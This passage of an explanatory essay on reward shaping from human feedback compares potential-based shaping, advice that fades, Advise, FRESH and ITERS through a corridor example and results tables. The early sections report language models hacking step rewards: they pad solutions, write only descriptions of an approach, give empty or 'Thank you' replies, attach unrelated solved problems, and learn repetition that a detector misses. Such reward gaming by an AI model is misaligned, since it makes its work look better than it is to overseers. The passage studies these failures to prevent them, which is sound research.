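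Besides padding its solutions, the language model eventually stopped solving problems and only described how it would approach them. The reward model tended to give high scores to these opening descriptions, which were hard to get wrong because they attempted nothing, and low scores to steps that tried to solve the problem and made mistakes. Adding up the scores made the descriptions more likely and the incorrect steps less likely.

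Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum of the step scores with the minimum. The value of each step up to the lowest-scoring one is the lowest score from that step onwards, and later steps have a value of zero. Suppose a solution has scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.7. The sum is 2.7 and the minimum is 0.3. Adding ten idle steps that score 0.9 each would raise the sum to 11.7 but leave the minimum at 0.3.

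With the minimum, training stayed stable for over 200 steps and average accuracy rose to 49.3 per cent, slightly above the 48.3 per cent for a model rewarded only for correct answers. Also rewarding correct answers on a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3 per cent. Almost all of that gain came from one set of competition problems, where accuracy rose from 60.0 to 82.5 per cent. Models trained with step scores needed about 30 per cent as many training steps as models trained without them to reach the same accuracy on one of the tests.

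Using the minimum step score as the reward delayed exploitation but didn't prevent it. After 270 training steps without checked answers, the language model began to write responses such as "Thank you" or nothing. The reward model scored these highly because it judges each step without knowing whether anything will follow. Using the minimum also gives the language model little reason to continue after one safe step, since another step can't raise the score and may lower it.

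Checking answers did not always prevent a collapse either. In one run with doubled step rewards, the model began to produce long, repetitive solutions that still reached the correct answer, and training collapsed within five updates. Treating solutions as wrong when a detector flagged repetition barely helped, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed.

These failures don't show that people would praise padding. The labellers rated solutions by a model that had not been trained on their labels, so they never saw a model exploit those labels, and Cheng and colleagues say that endless repetition was missing from the data. Knox and Stone's first experiment with the car had the same weakness. Cheng and colleagues also trained the reward model to sort steps into two classes, though the labellers had used three. If neutral steps count as positive, as in Lightman and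 colleagues' scoring, the reward model can't learn that a restatement is worth less than a step that makes progress.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a similar failure with a different use of human feedback. Researchers trained a model to write critiques of answers, and a program set the reward by comparing them with critiques that people had written. When the researchers measured how many of the human points the model covered, it wrote far too many critiques. They changed the measure to discourage this, but later in training the model repeated identical critiques, and its step reward rose while its judgments got worse. The researchers then had the program check for repetition before comparing critiques.

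Reward models trained on other models' labels have the same trouble. In *ScalePRM* (2025), the language model wrote more steps under two kinds of step reward and put everything into one step under another. Without rules on format, it also learned to attach an unrelated problem that it could already solve, and received full marks despite failing the assigned one. In *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (2026), where automatic checks supplied the rewards, a bonus for longer answers led to blank lines and repeated steps. The researchers phased in the bonus to prevent this.

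### Paying for the change in a score

Rewarding the increase in a score, instead of the score itself, removes the reward for idle steps. Suppose a solution has a 30 per cent chance of success before a step and 80 per cent afterwards. Without discounting, the step earns 0.5 and restating it earns 0. With a γ of 0.9, restating it earns 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.08, which penalises padding.

*SHAPE* (2026) uses this idea, but estimates the potential automatically and applies a discount that depends on the length of each stretch of text. It reports better results on several tests with considerably fewer tokens, the pieces of words that a language model writes one at a time. The shaping theorem covers such a discount only if the same discount applies to the reward for the answer.

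*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) rewards each step by the change in a model's score for the quality of the reasoning so far. The question alone scores 0, so these changes add up to the score of the finished response. The language model can't accumulate reward by adding steps that leave the score unchanged. But the potential at the end isn't zero, so the final score, taken alone, can change which response earns the most reward.

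*Length Value Model* (2026) proposes using a length predictor as the potential and notes that the standard guarantee no longer applies directly if the predictor changes while the language model trains. Devlin and Kudenko's result for changing potentials could still help, but only if, for each state, the program subtracts the same value it added earlier.

In all three, a program supplies the potential, so their results can't show whether people could. But a program could also take differences between human labels. In Uesato and colleagues' scheme, the label stays at 1 while the solution is sound and drops to 0 at the first mistake. If an empty solution also counts as 1, the differences are 0 for each sound step, −1 for the first mistake and 0 after that. Extra sound steps add no reward, and the labellers don't have to do anything new.

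The theorem would also require a deduction of 1 at the end of every solution with no mistakes, because its potential is still 1. The shaping rewards would then add up to the same total for every solution, and only the reward for the answer would differ. A designer who wants sound reasoning as well as correct answers would leave out that deduction. The labels would then act partly as a task reward that penalizes faulty reasoning by at most 1, however long the solution.

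### Agents that can undo what they did

Language models also work as agents that edit files, fill in forms and click through web pages. These agents can return the outside world to an earlier state. For example, an agent can put an item in a shopping basket, take it out and put it back in. If adding the item earns +1 and removing it earns 0, the agent gains reward each time it repeats this loop, as in the corridor example.

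The agent's transcript still grows with every click, so strictly speaking its states still form a tree. Whether the reward can reflect that history depends on how much of the transcript the reward model receives. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate graphical interfaces, defines the ideal step reward as a function of the current state, the action and the goal. If the state is just the current screen, this function has to give the same reward each time the item goes into the basket. The survey also warns that step rewards that are too dense encourage agents to exploit them.

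*Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) describes a reward model that reads the whole run before it scores each action. It could in principle give repeated actions lower scores, but only if it was trained to.

Giving step rewards a low weight limits the damage, as it did in the corridor. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) added rewards for reaching subgoals to the reward for completing tasks on websites. Large weights made the agents pursue subgoals at the expense of the task. Agents completed 36.4 per cent of the tasks with a weight of 0.3, and 30.9 to 32.1 per cent with a weight of 0.1 or less.

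For *ToolComp* (2025), annotators judged whether each step of an agent using software tools was a reasonable action towards the final answer. If it wasn't, they had to rewrite it before the agent could continue. The completed runs reach the answer, but the agent rarely has a mistake of its own to undo. The ratings therefore contain little information about how people would judge a step that returns to an earlier state, which determines whether an agent can gain reward by going in a loop.

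## Ways of using feedback that stop cycles from paying

Raters rarely cancel their own praise, so a designer can program the system to cancel it or leave it out of the agent's reward.

### Scoring situations and leaving the subtraction to the program

In the simplest design, people rate how promising a state looks rather than how good a step was. The program uses their scores as the potential Φ and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the task reward. Any fixed set of scores then satisfies the theorem, as long as the program uses the learner's γ and gives every end state a score of zero.

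Suppose γ is 0.9 in the corridor, entering G earns a task reward of 10, and a rater gives room A a 3 and room B a 7. The agent gains 3.3 for going from A to B and loses 4.3 for going back. A careless rater might swap the two scores.

| Choice in room B | Return without scores | Return with A = 3, B = 7 | Return with A = 7, B = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter G | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Go back to A, then walk to G | 8.1 | 1.1 | 5.1 |

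Entering G is better by 1.9 in every column, so the swapped scores don't change which policy is best. They still waste time, because they give 3.3 for stepping back from B to A, and an agent that has not yet found the goal will tend to take that step.

People don't have to produce the numbers themselves. Bahrpeyma describes a method by Okudo and Yamada (2021) in which people name only intermediate states on the way to the goal, which is easier than giving potentials. The method then converts these states into a potential. A program can also fit a potential to comparisons between situations, as Müller and Kudenko did in 2026 with a vision-language model making the comparisons. Bahrpeyma favours the general approach of learning the potential instead of the reward, but has not verified the guarantee claimed for Müller and Kudenko's method.

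Because the program keeps the scores, it can update stored steps when a rater changes their mind. A network trained to predict scores won't necessarily give an end state a score of zero, so the designer has to set that score to zero.

As with all potential-based shaping, an agent can't learn the task itself from the scores, or any preference that the task reward lacks, such as leaving more room around obstacles. Two actions that lead to the same state earn the same shaping, so a rater can't use the scores to show which is better.

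### When a program pays the scores directly

Skipping the subtraction and rewarding the agent with the score of each state it enters can make circling more rewarding than walking straight to the goal. In the corridor, with scores of 7 for B, 3 for A and 10 for G, circling returns about 51 and the direct walk returns 16.

Schubert, Oguz and Toussaint (2021), in *Plan-Based Relaxed Reward Shaping for Goal-Directed Tasks*, worked out when direct payment is safe. Their result covers tasks that continue after the agent arrives. Every step that ends at the goal pays 1, and every other step pays at most Δ, which is less than 1. If the best policy has the agent at the goal for good by step t₀, then an agent trained on the scores will also end up there whenever

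γ > Δ^(1/(t₀ − 1)).

With a t₀ of 20, γ has to exceed about 0.964 if the other scores go up to 0.5, and about 0.994 if they go up to 0.9. A high γ caused the trouble in the corridor, but it helps here because the agent loses nothing by arriving and collects the highest reward for as long as it stays. The guarantee covers only where the agent ends up, so the agent may take a poor route.

Schubert and colleagues accept this weaker guarantee because cancellation can slow learning. In their toy example, an agent must walk to a flag and grab it. The flag's position has a potential of 0.5. In one practice run the agent walks to the flag without grabbing it, and in another it walks the other way. With potential-based shaping, later penalties cancel the reward for reaching the flag, so after these two runs the agent rates both directions equally from its starting position. With direct rewards, it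 rates walking towards the flag higher.

In a simulated task where a robot had to push a box across a table, some agents trained on direct rewards succeeded consistently after about 300 attempts, while none did with potential-based shaping or with the task reward alone. The scores came from a rough plan that a program had computed. A person's scores would also have to stay below the reward for reaching the goal, but that rule is much easier to follow than making the rewards around every loop cancel out.

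### Turning praise for actions into a potential

People often want to comment on the agent's actions rather than its state. A potential can depend on both, but praise must be converted before it works as a potential. If a praised action has a potential of 1 and everything else has 0, the agent loses a point when it follows a praised action with an unpraised one, and it earns nothing for the first of two praised actions in a row.

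Harutyunyan and colleagues therefore had a program learn a potential whose differences reproduce the praise. For each action a in state s, with a′ as the action that the agent takes next, the potential satisfies on average

Φ(s, a) = −praise + γΦ(s′, a′).

This makes Φ the negative of the total praise the agent can expect from there on. Rearranging gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = praise. The program learns Φ and the agent's Q-values at the same time, and calculates each shaping reward from the latest estimates of Φ. The rater can press a key for any good action without thinking about potentials.

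However, the shaping still rewards any cycle that the praise rewarded. With the original corridor ratings of +1, 0 and +1, a γ of 0.99 and an agent that circles, Φ settles at −50.25 for going from A to B and −49.75 for going back. The shaping for the two steps is then +1 and 0, exactly what the rater gave.

The ordinary theorem works because shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same Φ(s). Here the amount differs between actions, so the agent has to add the potential back before it compares them. With a task reward of 10 for reaching G, an agent in room B faces these values:

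| Choice in room B | Value with shaping | Potential | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter G | 11 | −1 | 10 |
| Turn back and keep circling | 49.75 | −49.75 | 0 |

Harutyunyan and colleagues told designers to add back the *initial* potential. They also recommended starting it at zero, so adding it back didn't change the agent's choice. Bahrpeyma reports that Behboudian and colleagues later showed, by proof and by experiment, that the method can change the best policy. Adding back the *current* potential restores the guarantee that the best policy stays the same, but in their tests this removed much of the benefit of the advice.

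The original experiments had looked good partly because the advice was helpful. On the 20 × 20 grid, the raw bonus had trapped the agent in a loop, but the converted bonus made it learn faster than it did without advice. The shaping matches the bonus only once Φ has settled, and Φ may not have settled within 100 episodes.

In the pole-balancing task, the agent with the converted bonus eventually kept the pole upright for an average of 9,982 steps out of 10,000, compared with 9,511 with the raw bonus and 5,115 with no advice. But each version used the γ that suited it best, and for the converted bonus this was only 0.4, which makes an agent give little weight to distant rewards. With a γ of 0.8 for all three, the averages were 8,662 with the converted bonus, 6,357 with the raw bonus and 5,115 with no advice.

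Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues tried the method with people in *Shaping Mario with Human Advice* (2015). Volunteers watched a program learn a version of Super Mario at 25 decisions a second, and pressed a key when they thought it had done something good. They advised it for five episodes, pressing the key on only about 45 steps in total, and it then learned alone for another 95 episodes.

| Advice | Points during the advice | Points over the whole trial |
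|---|---|---|
| None | −376 | 470 |
| From people who did not know how the program represented the game | 401 | 677 |
| From people who did | 402 | 774 |

A few dozen key presses helped, and knowledge of the program made no significant difference. But the researchers compared advice only with no advice, not with adding the same key presses directly to the reward, so we can't tell from the trial whether the conversion helped. The trial also tested cycles only weakly, because nobody was giving feedback after the fifth episode and so nobody could praise a loop.

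### Taking each point back later

A program can also let people praise whatever they like, if it withdraws each point later in the episode. Bahrpeyma describes a method of this kind, Generalized Reward Matching, which researchers developed for the bonuses that encourage agents to explore. The program has to withdraw every point in full by the end of the episode, and withdraw more to make up for discounting. With a γ of 0.9, it has to withdraw 1/0.81, or about 1.23, points to cancel one point given two steps earlier.

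Praise then adds up to zero over the episode whatever the agent does, so the agent can't gain by circling. If the agent gets a point for going from A to B and then enters G, the program takes back that point on the last step by subtracting 1.11, and also cancels any praise for the last step itself. The agent therefore loses 1.11 in shaping for entering G, the same as with the repaired ratings.

The guarantee requires that a reward not depend on what the agent does afterwards. A person who presses a key during the run meets this condition, but one who watches the whole run before rating its steps may not. Long delays are also a problem because the deduction that cancels a reward grows with the delay. At a γ of 0.99, cancelling one point 500 steps later takes a deduction of about 152 points. An agent that can't observe how much is still to be deducted will learn from this as if it were a penalty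 for whatever it is doing at the time. The tests that Bahrpeyma reports used exploration bonuses in small grids, not human ratings.

### Advice that steers the agent and then fades

All these designs put the feedback into the reward. Behboudian and colleagues' own alternative, *policy-invariant explicit shaping*, keeps it out. The agent learns one set of values from the task reward and a separate set from the advice, and takes the action with the highest

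task value + ξ × advice value.

The weight ξ falls from 1 to 0 on a fixed schedule. Once it reaches zero, the agent chooses actions using only the task values, which the advice has never altered. Bahrpeyma reports that, under the method's conditions, the agent reaches the best policy even when the advice is misleading, and good advice can still speed up learning.

Until then, the agent can still circle. In the corridor, with a γ of 0.99 and a task reward of 10, entering G from B has a task value of 10, and going back to A before walking to G has a task value of 9.80. The advice value is 1 for entering G and 49.75 for going back and continuing to circle. The agent will therefore turn back until ξ drops below about 0.004, when the advice has almost no weight. If ξ falls only at the end of each episode, the episodes need a time limit, because otherwise the agent may never finish one.

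*Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that a fixed schedule can waste training on bad advice and withdraw good advice too soon.

The agent circles in this example because it adds up future advice. Knox and Stone had earlier tried eight ways of combining a person's feedback with a task reward. According to Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, two of these consistently did best:

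- *Action biasing* adds a weighted prediction of the person's rating to the value of each action, but only when the agent chooses what to do.
- *Control sharing* lets the agent take the action with the highest predicted rating some of the time, and otherwise follow what it has learned from the task reward.

Both methods use only the rating for the current action. In room B, action biasing raises the value of entering G but not of turning back, so the agent enters at any weight. This gives the agent the same protection as a myopic learner and the same weakness when someone praises the wrong move, but the agent can still look far ahead in pursuing the task reward.

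One of Knox and Stone's methods was potential-based, but Harutyunyan and colleagues note that it used only immediate feedback and assigned potentials to states rather than actions. Its results therefore don't show how well a better potential would have worked.

### Labels as evidence about the right action

Griffith and colleagues argue that even action biasing mistreats feedback, because it turns "right" and "wrong" into numbers of arbitrary size. Their program, Advise, treats each label as evidence, much like Ho and colleagues' signal-reading learner. It assumes that a label is correct with probability C. If an action has received Δ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the probability that it is a good action is

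C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

With C at 0.8, one "right" label gives a probability of 0.8, two give 0.94 and three give 0.98. Each "right" label multiplies the odds by 4. Contradictory labels cancel, and labels carry no information when C is 0.5.

The agent also learns from the task reward, which gives it a second set of probabilities. Advise multiplies the two sets and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose an agent in room B has received one "right" label for entering G and none for turning back, and only one of the two actions can be best. The label gives entering a probability of 0.8 and turning back 0.2. If learning from the task reward gives entering 0.3 and turning back 0.7, the products are 0.24 and 0.14, so the agent enters with a probability of about 63 per cent.

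The agent can't increase its return by repeating a loop of praised actions, because the labels never enter that return. It can still get into a loop if people label every move in it "right", but it has no reason to seek the loop out.

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with a simulated teacher in small versions of the games Pac-Man and Frogger. The scores below show how much more reward Advise earned in 300 episodes than an agent without feedback, as a share of the maximum possible reward. In the imperfect case, the teacher labelled half of the actions, and 80 per cent of its labels were correct.

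| Method | Pac-Man, perfect labels | Frogger, perfect labels | Pac-Man, imperfect labels | Frogger, imperfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Action biasing | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Control sharing | 0.34 | 0.07 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Adding feedback to the reward | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

Advise was clearly best with perfect labels, but not always with imperfect ones. The researchers also gave it an advantage by setting its estimate of C to the true value. When they set the estimate to 0.55 instead of 0.8, Advise learned little faster than an agent without feedback. Overestimating C happened to help in these games, but they warn that it can lead to a worse policy when labels are rare.

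The last row of the table leaves out some circling. Agents that added feedback to their reward could get stuck in endless loops when labels were rare or unreliable. In Frogger, the researchers had to limit each label to 1 point, compared with 500 for crossing the road. In Pac-Man, they used 100 points per label, and the agent moved back and forth between neighbouring squares until a ghost came near.

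Advise doesn't come with a proof that it preserves the best policy. Bahrpeyma places it among methods supported mainly by experiments. If a person makes the same mistake each time, more labels strengthen the error, and the agent then depends on its own experience to outweigh them.

### Twenty-six teachers, and what silence means

In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) replaced the simulated teacher with 26 people. Like Ho and colleagues, they argue that giving path-independent rewards is too demanding for a teacher, who would have to "keep track of an enormous amount of information".

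The volunteers watched recordings of Pac-Man and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. A program then learned the game with the help of each person's labels and an assumed C of 0.7. Since it always found a winning policy eventually, the researchers measured its average score over 1,000 games of learning.

| Source of labels | Average score, first board | Average score, second board |
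|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People, with no instruction about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence would mean "no mistake" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence would mean "could be better" | 459 | 410 |

The people did better than the simulated teacher, which the researchers had not expected. The simulated teacher marked every departure from one winning strategy as wrong, even a move that led to another win, while people could approve of several good strategies. Both evaluated the same recorded moves, so the difference came from their labels.

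People gave no label about 30 per cent of the time. Labels were least useful from people who believed that silence would count as approval. The researchers had told this group to press "correct" only when sure that Pac-Man had taken the best action, so these people may have withheld praise that the program could have used.

A program can also try to infer what a trainer's silence means, as Loftin and colleagues did in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (2014). If a trainer says nothing after a share p of right moves and a share q of wrong ones, silence multiplies the odds that a move was right by p/q. For a trainer who praises four right moves in five and never blames, p is 0.2 and q is 1, so silence cuts the odds to a fifth of what they were. If this trainer says nothing when the agent steps from B to A, even odds that the step was right become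 1 to 5. For a trainer who mostly blames, silence raises the odds that a move was right.

One version of their learner estimates p and q during training. Loftin and colleagues found that trainers differ in how they use silence, and that their learners needed less training than programs that treated feedback as numbers. But they ran the human trials on a task in which no choice affected the next, so an agent could not go in circles. For tasks with several steps, they used simulated trainers.

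A program that accounts for the rater's habits can treat the 0 for turning back in the corridor as negative feedback, without the rater having to rate any differently.

### Adding predicted feedback to the reward

*FRESH* (Xiao, Clark and colleagues, 2020) returns to adding feedback to the task reward, in games where the agent sees only the screen. A person looks through recordings of the agent's play and marks actions and states as good or bad, but can also answer "cannot tell" or skip the rest. A group of neural networks learns to predict the best action in each state. The agent receives an extra point if it takes that action and the networks agree closely enough, and nothing extra otherwise. The marks for states add reward in a similar way.

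In the Atari game Bowling, the agent averaged about 180 points, compared with about 150 for a human expert, and it matched the expert in Skiing. Other learning programs of the time did badly in both games.

Yet the original corridor ratings took this form, giving a point for a right move and nothing for a wrong one. The agreement threshold removes rewards where the networks' predictions are uncertain, which should leave fewer loops that earn reward by accident. It doesn't help when the networks predict correctly, and with high confidence, that a person would praise going from A to B. The choice of games may have helped, since a player can't take back a thrown ball or ski uphill. The same design is riskier for a robot that can wander around a building.

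### When the task reward itself is wrong

Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy, so using it is a mistake when the reward makes a bad policy optimal. Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification*, built a deliberately faulty grid task. The agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 for each step forward, but turning on the spot carried no penalty. It learned to turn forever, and potential-based shaping would have preserved that policy.

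The ITERS program trains the agent for a while, then shows the user the runs that score best under the current reward. The user marks stretches of unwanted behaviour and can explain why they are unwanted, for instance by pointing to four turns in a row. The program generates similar stretches, trains a network to recognise them and penalises them in the next round. The penalty grows if the user marks the same behaviour again.

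This order of work addresses a weakness of many earlier experiments, in which raters never saw an agent exploit their feedback. If the agent finds a loop that increases its reward, the user is likely to see it in one of the runs. Because the feedback can only penalise, it doesn't add new reward to a loop. But it can still make failing early attractive to the agent, just as punishing every step does when the map contains a pit.

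Gajcin and colleagues report that ITERS corrected the faults in the grid, in a driving task where the agent changed lanes too often, and in an inventory task where it ordered too many deliveries. The users were simulated and marked the faults by fixed rules. Real users might overlook a fault or mark different things from one round to the next.

### What each design asks of the rater

| Design | What the rater provides | Is a task reward needed? | Does the best policy stay best? |
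|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for situations, with the program subtracting | A score for each situation | Yes | Yes, if end states have a score of zero |
| Praise converted into a potential | Praise for actions | Yes | Only if the agent adds the current potential back |
| Praise withdrawn later | Praise during the run | Yes | Yes, if the program withdraws all of it by the end |
| Advice that fades | Any feedback on actions | Yes | Yes, once the advice has faded |
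| Advise | "Right" and "wrong" labels | No, where labels cover the task | No general proof |
| FRESH | "Good" and "bad" labels | Yes | No |
| ITERS | Marks on unwanted behaviour | Yes, even a faulty one | No, by intention |

Scoring situations gives the strongest guarantee for the least effort, but people don't naturally judge this way. Some people rated the dogs based on the kind of tile. Those ratings would have been safe after subtraction but not much help, because a potential that is the same all along the path doesn't indicate which way to go.

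Labeling actions is closer to what people already do, and the trial with 26 teachers suggests that ordinary people can do it well. The methods in Bahrpeyma's classification that learn from a live trainer either replace the task reward or act on the agent's choices, and none adds the trainer's feedback to the task reward as shaping.

The designer has fewer options when there is no task reward. The agent then learns nothing from subtracted scores, and it has nothing to follow once advice fades. The designer can read labels as evidence, as Advise does, or treat them as advantage, as COACH does. Otherwise, the remaining protections against cycles are a myopic learner or a task that continues after the goal.
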